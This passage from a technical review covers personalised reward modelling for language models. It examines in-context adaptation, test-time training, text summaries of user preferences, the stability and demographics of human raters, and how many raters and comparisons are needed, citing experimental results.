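Language models can often learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (in-context learning). A developer could therefore put the user's past choices directly into the model's input instead of using the vector. In early tests, Barreto and colleagues gave large language models from 2024 ten example choices, and the models predicted further choices no better than chance.

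Training a model to predict a person's choices from earlier ones does not necessarily help. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters to do this from four earlier choices. They then swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those earlier choices, using only swaps that also reversed the correct prediction. The models changed just 14% of the predictions they had initially got right.

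The models did use the examples in some way. In the two-type test, including them raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. But its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%, so it had probably memorised which sets of examples went with which training choices. Adding an instruction to pay attention to the labels raised test accuracy by less than a point on the two-type data and lowered it by 1.7 points on the four-type data. Much larger models may handle the labels better.

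In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) examine what a network can compute from such examples. Their method has three steps.

1. Represent each comparison by the feature gap d between its two answers and a label, +1 or −1, for which one the person chose.
2. Train a network on many people's comparisons, each time hiding the label of one comparison and predicting it from the person's others.
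3. For a new person, put their comparisons into the input. No parameters change.

They analyse a network with one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism inside language models. It predicts that the new label is +1 with probability

σ(m · U d_new), where m is the average of (label × d) over the examples

and U is a learned matrix. This is closely related to the adaptation of user weights in the previous section. The vector m points in the direction of a single gradient step from zero, and U rescales it. For the three comparisons in the earlier example about detail and warmth, m is (0.67, −0.67).

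A single step can get trade-offs wrong. For example, a person might put a weight of 4 on detail and 1 on warmth. If each comparison differs by one unit in just one of these qualities, this person picks the more detailed answer 98% of the time and the warmer one 73% of the time. The average labels are 0.96 and 0.46, a ratio of about 2 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If a new answer is 3 units warmer than its rival but 1 unit less detailed, the true reward gap is 3 − 4 = −1. Using the average labels as weights gives 3 × 0.46 − 0.96 = 0.42, which predicts the wrong choice. More examples make the averages more precise but don't remove the distortion, and no fixed U can correct it for everyone.

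Sun and colleagues prove that for some populations this error remains even with unlimited examples. They conclude that in-context adaptation from choices alone is impossible even for expressive networks, but their proof covers only the one-layer network. The choices do contain the necessary information, since ordinary logistic regression would recover the weights 4 and 1 from enough of them. A deeper network could in principle do something similar by taking several steps.

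They solve this by recording how long people take to choose, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard psychological model of decisions, the average label divided by the average response time is proportional to the reward gap. In the example, the ratios are 8 for detail and 2 for warmth, which restores the 4-to-1 balance.

Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% on simulated people from a different population than the training data. Sun and colleagues also used recorded food choices by 42 real people. With 16 examples from people left out of training, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 70.5%. The only baseline in these tests was the same kind of network without response times, so they don't show whether the network with response times beats logistic regression. The theory also averages over several people who share the same tastes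 and answer the same questions. If people were comparing chatbot answers, their response times would partly reflect the answers' length and their own reading speed.

### Parameters updated for each user

Wang and colleagues' own solution is test-time training, which stores a user's choices in the network's parameters.

1. Run the reward model on both answers in each past comparison, and record the activations k inside one of its layers at the end of each answer.
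2. For each comparison, update a matrix W in that layer: W ← W + η v (k_chosen − k_rejected)ᵀ. The vector v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is the step size.
3. Score new answers with the updated matrix. The past comparisons no longer need to be in the input.

Before any of this, the team trains the whole model on many users so that these updates improve its predictions. In a single layer, and in the simplest case, the updates change a new answer's reward by an amount proportional to

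Σ (k_chosen − k_rejected) · k_new,

summed over the user's past comparisons. An answer gains reward if its activations are more like those of answers the user chose than those of answers the user rejected. Reversing all the past choices reverses the change exactly. When Wang and colleagues repeated their label-swapping test, the method changed 78% of its initially correct predictions.

This formula is again a weighted sum of features, with the activations k_new as the features and the summed gaps as the user's weights. In its simplest form, test-time training is therefore a shared-feature model with thousands of features and a quick rule for setting the weights. The full method updates several layers, so its rewards are not exactly linear in fixed features.

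The tests used three sets of simulated users, each of whom supplied four past comparisons. These are the results with the 0.5-billion-parameter model.

| Users | Pooled model | Past choices in the input | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, two types | 49.9% | 53.3% | 75.4% |
| UltraFeedback, four types | 58.4% | 60.5% | 64.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 51.1% | 61.3% |

It was also 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as keeping the past choices in the input. Replacing its update rule with one designed for predicting text brought accuracy back to about the level of the pooled model.

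Wang and colleagues compared eight baselines across three datasets and two base models. In five of the six combinations, the best baseline was the method from *One Adapts to Any*, which uses shared reward features. In the two-type test with the smaller model, it predicted 69.6% of choices, compared with 50.2% for variational preference learning. These results are some evidence against the view that a few weighted features are too rigid.

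These datasets could not have confirmed that view anyway, because a shared-feature model can represent all of their simulated users exactly. A fair test would need people whose tastes change with the topic in ways that a few features can't capture.

Variational preference learning scored 74.8% with the same two types of user in its original paper. The two papers used different base models and numbers of past choices, but a gap this large suggests that the method's performance depends heavily on training details.

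### A summary the user can read

*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLUS, a method in which z is a short piece of text. PLUS trains the model that writes this text together with the reward model. An earlier method, *RLPF* (2024), trained a model to summarise a user's past activities, and rewarded summaries from which a fixed language model could predict what the user did next.

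1. The summary writer, a language model, receives a few of the user's past choices and describes the user's preferences in under 50 or 100 words.
2. The reward model takes the summary, a query and an answer, and outputs a score. Training minimises the usual logistic loss.
3. The summary writer earns log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)), where z is its summary, and reinforcement learning makes high-earning summaries more likely.
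4. Steps 1 to 3 repeat, so each model adjusts to changes in the other.

The baselines for PLUS included a pooled model, variational preference learning, a reward model given the user's past choices, and one given summaries from an untrained summarizer. On an UltraFeedback test with two user types and a 0.5-billion-parameter reward model, these baselines correctly predicted 58% to 60% of choices. PLUS predicted 69.4%, about the same as a reward model given the user's true type. With four user types, PLUS predicted 62.1%, well below the 70.6% for a model given the true type.

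When GPT-4o wrote the summaries and Nam and colleagues trained only a 3-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy in the two-type test was 59.3%, compared with 69.9% when they trained both the summary writer and the reward model. In another test, they trained on users who preferred to read about cats or dogs and tested on users who preferred birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 93.7% of these users' choices correctly, compared with 72.5% for a model given past choices as input and 44.8% for variational preference learning. PLUS had apparently learned to name whatever the user liked, whereas the hidden vector in variational preference learning was tied to cats and dogs.

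Results on real people are much weaker. Nam and colleagues trained models on data from 1,000 PRISM participants and predicted the participants' choices in new conversations. PLUS scored 62.9% and the pooled model 59.8%, but a model that estimates a spread of scores without knowing the user reached 61.8%. With about 1,000 test comparisons, a difference of one point could easily be due to chance. For unseen users, PLUS scored lower than the pooled model, at 59.7% compared with 62.9%.

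The best argument for text, which doesn't depend on these scores, is that a user can read a summary, delete something private or correct a mistake, which isn't possible with a vector of 512 numbers. A summary also works with models that weren't involved in training the summarizer. Nam and colleagues gave PLUS summaries to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and asked them which of two answers a PRISM participant had chosen.

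| Conversations | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with summary | GPT-4.1 alone | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About values | 65.7% | 77.3% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| On controversial subjects | 52.2% | 73.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| With unseen users | 65.9% | 72.1% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

So general models can make some use of information about a person, although these models were given a trained summary rather than the raw choices that Barreto and colleagues supplied. The summaries helped the stronger model much less. For unseen users, GPT-4.1 predicted choices better with no information about the person than GPT-4o did with a summary, which suggests that much of what is predictable in these choices depends little on the individual. Both models are far behind the best ones of late 2026, and I expect current models to need a summary even less for such predictions.

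Nam and colleagues also had GPT-4o write answers with and without the summaries, and a reward model scored the ones written with these summaries higher 72% of the time. The reward model used participants' own ratings of what they value in an assistant. But it correctly predicted only 62.3% of unseen users' choices, slightly fewer than the pooled model, so its scores are weak evidence that people would prefer answers written with the summaries.

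The main danger of describing preferences in text is that the description can go beyond what the choices support. In the PRISM experiments, each summary was based on three past comparisons. Suppose a user is indifferent to ten independent qualities, such as length and formality, and every pair of answers differs in all of them. For any one quality, there is a 25% chance that the three chosen answers all differ from the rejected ones in the same direction. The chance that at least one of the ten looks like a consistent preference is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. An untrained summary writer made this kind of mistake by reporting that a user who simply preferred one kind of pet liked short, factual information.

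Training discourages claims that lead to wrong predictions, but it barely penalizes false claims that rarely affect predictions. It also doesn't directly reward the model that writes the summaries for expressing doubt, whereas a bell curve can show uncertainty by being wide. Nam and colleagues suggest letting users edit their summaries, which could catch some of these errors, but no users did so in the experiments.

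A model given a summary may also extend it further. One PRISM participant's summary listed autonomy as something the person valued. The personalised answer to a query about the appeal of owning cats suggested that the animals' autonomy might suit the user's "appreciation for independence".

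## Whether real raters differ in stable, predictable and few ways

A personal reward model can help only if people's differences last until they next use the system, and if the developer can learn those differences from facts about a person or from a modest number of choices. Researchers build simulated users to meet these conditions, but the evidence on whether real people meet them is thin and mostly discouraging.

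### Whether people make the same choice twice

The simplest test of stability is to show people the same two answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to queries from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to facts about the participant and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

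| Original choice | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

With so few pairs, chance could move the overall rate by about ten points either way. Some of the 24 changes may also not be reversals, because participants could call the answers about equal the second time, and the team presumably counted that as a change.

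A person's repeat rate limits how well any model can predict their choices. Suppose someone favours one answer in each pair with probability 0.8 and decides afresh each time. They repeat their earlier choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a model that knows their tastes perfectly predicts 80% of their choices. If instead they always choose the same answer in 36% of pairs and choose at random in the rest, the repeat rate is again 68%, but the best possible accuracy is only 68%. For any mix of pairs, a repeat rate of 68% means that the best possible accuracy is between 68% and 80%.

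For the "much better" choices, the same reasoning gives a limit between 74% and 85%. The team's reward model, which used each person's memories but the same feature weights for everyone, predicted 72.8% of these choices by new participants. Personal weights could therefore have added at most about 12 points, and perhaps almost nothing.

To find out how much of the disagreement between people is lasting, a developer also needs to know how often two different people agree on the same pairs. If z is a person's chance of preferring the first answer, as in the earlier game, then

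agreement with oneself − agreement with another person = 2 × Var(z).

If everyone has a z of 0.51, people agree with themselves 50% of the time and with each other 50% of the time, so the difference is zero. If 51% of people always choose the first answer and 49% always choose the second, people agree with themselves every time but with each other only half the time. The memory study can't be used to measure agreement between people, because participants judged answers to their own queries. Community Alignment could provide both rates if some of its raters judged the shared queries again.

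*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports how much annotators agreed with themselves and with each other on a different task. They labelled techniques of social influence in texts, and later labelled some of the texts again. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.44 with themselves and 0.32 with each other. By this measure, they disagreed with their own earlier labels about four-fifths as much as they disagreed with each other. Some of the changes may be improvements, since the annotators gained experience in between. Experts agreed with themselves more than non-experts did, at 0.51 against 0.39.

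Judgements of taste can be steadier than this. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled a stylistic habit in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels. When the same items reappeared without warning, one person kept 61 of 80 labels and the other kept 67. Answers may be steadier still when the question leaves less room for taste. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high stability when people rated the similarity of two answers a second time, with the order reversed.

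### Why people change their answers

In a reliability model, a changed answer is a mistake. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that often the person had no preference, or made one up on the spot from whatever came to mind. They searched PRISM for participants who had rated nearly identical exchanges more than once. In 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

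In 44 of the 136, the query, the answer and the model were identical. The team judged that 25 of these reflected no real preference and 14 reflected a preference made up on the spot. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

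These ratings may exaggerate how unstable people's choices are. PRISM participants often rated several answers side by side, so a greeting could get a lower score merely because it appeared next to a better one. The person might still make the same choice between any two of the greetings.

The team also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. When the same person rated two prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Giving less weight to inconsistent raters can therefore favour one side of a dispute. Part of the link between consistency and higher ratings may come from the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has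 little room to be inconsistent.

Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency among raters. This counts against models that predict a rater's reliability from such traits, at least for this kind of judgement. But experts labelled social influence more consistently, so relevant knowledge may be a more useful predictor.

Carelessness is also hard to tell from a weak preference. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give each user an attentiveness η between 0 and 1:

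P(first answer chosen) = ½ + η · (p − ½),

where p is the share of the population that prefers the first answer. A user who picks the first answer 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a p of 0.6, or have an η of 0.2 with a p of 1. Repeating the question doesn't help, because either user would repeat their choice 52% of the time. Cai and Li get round this by having two models of different quality write the answers and assuming that the better model's average win rate is known and is the same for all users. Under that assumption, an attentive user with minority tastes looks careless, which is the problem Ben had in the earlier example.

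People also often fail to notice when someone changes their choice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to compare AI answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the page that asked for an explanation secretly showed the rejected answer as the chosen one, and people missed the swap 91% of the time. Some then praised the answer they had rejected. This suggests that many choices leave little trace in memory. The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data, because ordinary annotation records the choice before anyone could swap it, and Wu did not ask people to choose again.

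### Whether working conditions change what raters reward

A rater's judgement might also shift for hours or weeks and then shift back. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that raters under prolonged strain come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If a fraction f of comparisons comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ, then the chance of that choice in the pooled data rises by f × δ.

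In one illustration, f is 0.2 and δ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53% to 47% in favour of the comforting answer. The reward model learns a reward gap of 0.12 between the two answers. With a penalty weight τ of 0.1, that gap multiplies the policy's odds of giving the comforting answer by e^1.2, or 3.3. A policy that would have given each answer half the time now gives the comforting one 77% of the time. Collecting more comparisons under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because strained raters all lean the same way.

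The reasoning is sound if f and δ are this large, but nobody has measured either for preference comparisons. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose the values for illustration and present the idea as a hypothesis. Their evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material. They predict, among other things, that raters increasingly prefer validating answers as they see more of this material. Only the companies hold the records needed to test this prediction.

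Researchers have measured drift in other labelling tasks. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their median time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, and they gave longer runs of the same label. But they spent about as long on tweets they all agreed on as on tweets they all labelled differently, so speed alone did not explain the disagreement. In the study of annoying prose, one annotator marked 5.6% of recent items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was done on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The team had analysed the first batch before the second began, which may have influenced the annotator.

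Much drift of this kind would cancel in a comparison, as a rater's general generosity does. Only a change in what the rater values would affect the choice. If such changes are common, they cause the most trouble for free user weights. When all of a person's comparisons come from one sitting, the fitted weights mix that day's mood with lasting taste. Testing the weights on comparisons from the same sitting would hide this problem, so the test comparisons should come from another day.

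A context model averages over many people's moods, which keeps those moods from biasing it unless people with the same recorded facts also work under the same conditions. If one stressed team supplies most of the raters from a country, the model may treat the effects of their stress as a national preference. A reliability parameter can't represent the effect of mood on what a rater prefers, only on how consistently they rate.

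### Whether facts about people predict their judgements

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets in which 2,614 people made 147,297 judgements of the intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment of texts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating from the text alone, or from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, an ID number for the person, or both.

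When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, the four facts improved predictions a little and the ID improved them much more. Adding the facts to the ID made no substantial difference. When the test used new raters, neither helped. This is expected for the ID, since the training data contains nothing about those raters, but facts about age or education should have helped if they shape how people judge.

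Demographic facts helped with familiar raters because a combination of them can identify a single person. The gains were mainly for raters whose combination was unique in the data. If only one rater is a 62-year-old Asian man with a graduate degree, the model can learn his habits without learning anything about age, race or education.

*Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It uses ratings of hate speech and toxicity, converted to yes or no. Orlikowski and others had earlier found no benefit from demographics on the same toxicity data. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that this was because the earlier study used only one fact about each rater at a time, and they combine facts such as education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. The table gives their F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false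 alarms and have a maximum of 1. The columns with facts are for their own method.

| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with facts | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

The headline result comes from the first row, where the text-only model is unusually weak. With the other two encoders, the gain on hate speech is smaller than the variation between training runs. The gain on toxicity is more robust, at about 0.03. But part of the remaining gain may arise because the text-only model was trained on majority verdicts, whereas the others were trained on individual ratings, which all the models are tested on.

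The study also split the data by text. Of the 2,316 hate-speech raters, 2,315 appear in the training data, so the model had already seen ratings from nearly everyone in the test. The study used more facts about each rater than Orlikowski and colleagues did, so even more raters have a unique combination of them. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that demographics help with raters seen in training but not with new ones.

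Zhang and Çöltekin also report that raters with similar learned vectors share an education level 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as chance would predict. But the network computes those vectors from demographic facts, so raters with similar demographics would tend to have similar vectors even without training.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, obtained good results on some of the offensiveness and politeness ratings that Orlikowski and colleagues used. Their network sends each judgement to different subnetworks depending on who the rater is. It beat every competing model on toxicity for all demographic groups, and on offensiveness for all groupings except race. Its inputs include demographic facts and a learned vector for each rater. Between 40% and 92% of raters, depending on the dataset, appear in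 both the training and test data. The closest competing model uses the same kinds of information, so the gain over it probably comes from the network's design.

A developer could also skip training and tell a language model which group to imitate. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-Demographic* with 23 open-weight models on the politeness, intimacy and offensiveness ratings. They compared the distribution of each model's predicted ratings with the distribution of the named group's ratings. Their score is 1 for a perfect match and falls the further probability has to move along the five-point scale to make the two distributions match.

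In one example, four men and four women rated how offensive a Reddit comment about laws on women's bodies was. Both groups gave the same average rating, but the men's ratings clustered in the middle of the scale while the women's split between the two ends. Telling Llama 70B to answer as a man raised its match with the men's ratings from 0.76 to 0.91. Telling it to answer as a woman raised its match with the women's only from 0.64 to 0.67, because the model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

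Without a description of the rater, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. Descriptions moved instruction-tuned models towards majority groups and away from minority groups, so the average effect across groups was close to zero. This split was largest on offensiveness, where combining two facts in a description made the harm worse. The models did not show this asymmetry before instruction tuning.

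| Study | Did the model learn from the test raters' other judgements? | Effect of demographic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Orlikowski and colleagues, new texts | Yes | Small gain, much less than from an ID |
| Orlikowski and colleagues, new raters | No | No gain |
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Yes, for nearly all raters | Gain, small with two of three encoders |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, for 40% to 92% of raters | Gain on some tasks, combined with rater identity |
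| Occhipinti and colleagues | No, prompting only | Better for majority groups, worse for minority groups |

None of these tasks is a preference comparison. If older people rate every comment as more toxic by the same amount, the difference cancels when they compare two comments, so a real demographic effect on ratings might be useless to a reward model. Age could also change which answer people choose without changing their average rating.

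The survey behind Community Alignment is more relevant, because people chose among four answers. Zhang and colleagues found that people within each of the five countries varied widely on both value dimensions, so country is a poor predictor of which values someone prefers in an answer. This variation somewhat overstates lasting differences, because each participant saw only about seven prompts per dimension, if the prompts were evenly divided. Even random choices among the three hand-written answers would produce scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

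Context models therefore have little support if the context is only age, gender, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues cite evidence that a rater's values and past judgements predict new judgements better than demographic labels do. So the PRISM test suggested earlier should give the context model participants' survey answers about their values and what they want from an assistant.

### Whether a few dimensions are enough

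A model with free user weights doesn't need any facts about people, but it does need their choices to vary in a few consistent ways. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tests this by splitting each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u.

Setting every rater's personal part, δ_u, to zero leaves a pooled model, so the change in accuracy measures what the personal part adds. The team fitted the model to 200 Community Alignment raters, who had a median of 225 comparisons each. It predicted about 67.0% of held-out choices, versus 64.0% for an existing reward model. Removing the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, well within the noise. The result was the same for raters with at least 250 comparisons, and when the team removed the penalty on the personal part. On PRISM, another randomly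 chosen rater's weights predicted a person's choices about as well as the person's own weights did.

The same paper found that LoRe's released code formatted chosen and rejected answers differently, so a model could tell them apart by stray brackets and quotation marks. Fixing this lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. The team reports that LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the fault had affected their published results. Those results therefore no longer support the earlier argument that a frozen reward model's features contain information about how people differ. On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only about 61% of new ones, which means it had mostly memorised the training choices.

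A method that finds no differences between raters might be unable to detect them, which simulated users can help check. When the team created 60 users with different tastes, a user's own weights beat another user's by 40 percentage points. When they gave PRISM participants artificial tastes that divided them into two opposed groups, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the method could still miss a weaker taste, because the artificial one was very strong. It was half as long as a typical vector of feature gaps, which would make it 32 times the size of an average gap if the gaps were spread evenly over all 4,096 features.

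As with PersonalLLM, success on simulated users shows which structures a method can detect, but not whether real people's preferences have those structures. The researcher also decides how strong the simulated users' preferences are and whether they ever change.

The team also tried to name the directions it had learned. The shared direction leans towards confident, helpful, fluent, varied, factual and well-formatted answers, and away from repetition. Length hardly matters, since the longer answer won only 51% of the time. The associations with the named qualities are weak, with cosines below 0.08, where 1 is perfect alignment. They also depend on which language model wrote the examples that define each concept. For repetition, examples from two language models gave directions that were nearly unrelated and slightly opposed. The names describe only what raters have in common, because the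 personal directions were almost identical to the shared one.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, are more optimistic. They use a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a text's embedding into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then describe in words the features that predict people's choices. They report that a small number of these features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. An earlier version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, puts the number at 5 to 10 in six datasets. One feature shows that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic answers.

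People may differ in many ways even if a few features explain most of their choices. If everyone wants clear, accurate answers, those two features may predict most choices, while people still differ in dozens of minor tastes. More relevantly, Movva and colleagues also learned personal weights for the more subjective features in Community Alignment, and report better predictions on the same dataset where the other team found no gain.

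The difference may lie in how much each method has to learn. If the developer first picks readable features on which tastes plausibly vary, the method only has to learn a few weights from each person's choices. The other method had to learn both the directions in 4,096 features and the weights at the same time, from 200 raters. Fitting both kinds of weights to the same raters and comparing them on the same held-out choices would test this explanation.

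Studies may also find few personal differences because raters saw answers that were too similar. Zhang and colleagues show that standard training methods can't learn a preference for traditional or survival values from PRISM's answers. In their tests, the method later used for Community Alignment raised the share of answer sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. A lack of variety is therefore a weaker explanation for Community Alignment than for PRISM.

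It is then sensible to start free user weights at the shared weights, with a penalty strong enough to keep a person there unless their choices clearly show different preferences. A context model can fall back on shared preferences in the same way through its constant entry. The room for improvement is also limited. If Community Alignment raters repeat their choices about as often as the participants in the memory study, no model could predict more than 68% to 80% of those choices, and the shared weights already predict 67%.

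Models of reliability fare better on this evidence than the other two. With only one dimension, each person's weight is a β, and only 13 of 1,000 fitted weights were negative, although the penalty also discouraged negative values. Positive β's change only how confident a prediction is, so accuracy can't show whether they are useful, but the logistic loss could.

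## How many raters and comparisons are needed

Lasting differences among real raters seem to be small, so detecting them takes a lot of data. A developer who can pay for 1,000 comparisons could ask 1,000 people one question each, or 20 people 50 questions each. Asking more people covers more of the population but reveals less about each person.

### Many raters or many comparisons from each

Barreto and colleagues analyse this choice for a fixed predictor, one that the developer settled on before seeing the comparisons. The predictor has one average loss on the comparisons collected and another over the whole population of users. Suppose m raters, drawn at random, make n comparisons each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two averages then differ by at most

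(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18·g·m·(V_within/n + V_between))], with g = ln(2/δ).

The loss is the logistic loss, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within measures how much the loss varies across one rater's comparisons, averaged over raters. V_between measures how much the average loss differs between raters.

Suppose the predictor always favours detailed answers, while 80% of people are like Ann, who usually prefers them, and 20% are like Ben, who usually doesn't. The predictor does well for people like Ann and badly for people like Ben, so its loss varies between raters. Its loss also varies within a rater, because Ann sometimes picks the short answer. A random sample of 20 people contains four like Ben on average, but it could easily contain two or six. Asking the same 20 people more questions gives a better estimate of each person's average loss, but it doesn't change how many of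 them are like Ben. Only more raters can reduce the error from having too many or too few people like Ben in the sample, which is why n divides V_within in the formula but not V_between.

The table uses invented variances of 0.04 within raters and 0.02 between them, with δ at 0.05.

| Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.039 |
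| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.056 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 0.169 |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 0.014 |

For a given number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each one comes from a different rater, and Barreto and colleagues suggest collecting data that way where possible.

The bound exaggerates how much precision is lost by using few raters. If both variances were zero, a single comparison would reveal the population's loss exactly, yet the formula still gives 0.123 for 20 raters. The remaining term allows for rare people with extreme losses. The ordinary standard error, √((V_within/n + V_between)/m), is 0.008 for 1,000 raters with one comparison each and 0.032 for 20 raters with 50 each. The second plan's standard error is therefore about four times as large as the first's, while its bound is nearly eight times as large.

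Recruiting and training raters also costs money. If taking on a new rater costs as much as c comparisons, the standard error for a given budget is smallest at about

n = √(c · V_within / V_between).

With the variances above, the best number is four or five comparisons per rater if c is 10, and ten if c is 50.

Because the predictor is fixed, the result applies most directly to testing a finished reward model. Lee and colleagues, whose variational method represents each user as a bell curve, ran their Reddit summary tests on 20 unseen users, who supplied an average of 1,146 comparisons each, or nearly 23,000 in total. If a personal model's advantage over a pooled one varied between users with a standard deviation of five percentage points, then even with that many comparisons, the chance selection of those 20 people could shift the average advantage by about two points either way.

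### What one comparison per rater cannot teach

Training a personal model also requires learning each rater's weights. With only one comparison per rater, some set of weights will nearly always make the rater's choice look likely, whatever the shared reward features are. The training loss can then approach zero even if the features capture nothing about people. Such data are also equivalent to anonymous comparisons, which cannot show whether raters disagree with each other or are each indifferent.

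Besides adding data, a second comparison from each rater begins to show which tastes go together. With enough raters, two comparisons each could in principle reveal the shared features, but they would still provide little information about any one rater's weights.

Barreto and colleagues' second bound limits how much worse a predictor learned from the comparisons can be than the best one available. The main change is that g becomes ln(2N/δ), where N is the number of predictors needed to approximate every one that training could produce. Because of the logarithm, g grows slowly as the predictors become more flexible, and multiplying N by 1,000 adds only 6.9 to it.

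Giving each person their own free weights makes g large. If each person's weights could take just ten values, N would be 10 to the power of the number of people in the population, and g would grow by 2.3 with each person added. Unless there were more raters than people, the bound would exceed 1, the largest possible loss, and so guarantee nothing.

Barreto and colleagues avoid this problem by treating adaptation as part of the predictor. To predict one of a rater's choices, the developer first fits the weights to a sample of that rater's other comparisons. Training now fits only the shared features, so N no longer depends on the number of people. But each rater has to supply the comparisons used for adaptation as well as the one to be predicted. If adaptation uses ten comparisons, the advice to take one from each rater becomes advice to take 11, and 1,000 comparisons cover 90 raters. If it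 uses 30, the advice becomes to take 31, and 1,000 comparisons cover only 32 raters.

In their tests on simulated users, accuracy for unseen users rose with the number of raters, as the theory predicts. Each unseen user had to supply about ten comparisons before personal weights clearly beat the pooled model. The simulated users of Shenfeld and colleagues needed only about five, probably because they differ from one another in fewer ways.

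One choice between two answers can at best halve the number of possible users. Barreto and colleagues' 13 likes and dislikes define 8,192 users, so telling them all apart takes at least 13 perfectly chosen questions. Shenfeld and colleagues gave each user two traits, such as a preference for long or short answers. This makes 84 possible users, so seven questions could be enough. These figures assume that people always choose according to their tastes. If they choose against them one time in five, each choice carries at most 28% as much information, and the minimum for Barreto and colleagues' users rises from 13 questions to about 47. A model can predict many choices without identifying a user exactly, so a useful model may need fewer questions. The amount of feedback needed depends on how many independent tastes people have and how consistently they follow them.

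Sharing features across people greatly reduces the feedback needed. Shenfeld and colleagues found that training a separate reward model for each user took about 25 times as many comparisons to reach the same performance as sharing features.

### LoRe's published results

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, variational preference learning and PAL on three datasets, using the same 4,096 frozen features for all four. The table shows the percentage of unseen users' choices that each method predicted correctly.

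| Test | Comparisons from each unseen user | Pooled | Variational preference learning | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 9 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse users | 9 | 87.2 | 84.1 | 87.1 | 93.6 |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 9 | 93.1 | 92.8 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Reddit summaries, 100 comparisons per rater | 50 | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
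| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per rater | 50 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 3.9 | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |

The PersonalLLM result seems plausible. The simulated users have the low-rank structure that LoRe assumes, and every comparison pairs a user's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, so nine comparisons could reveal a lot about a user.

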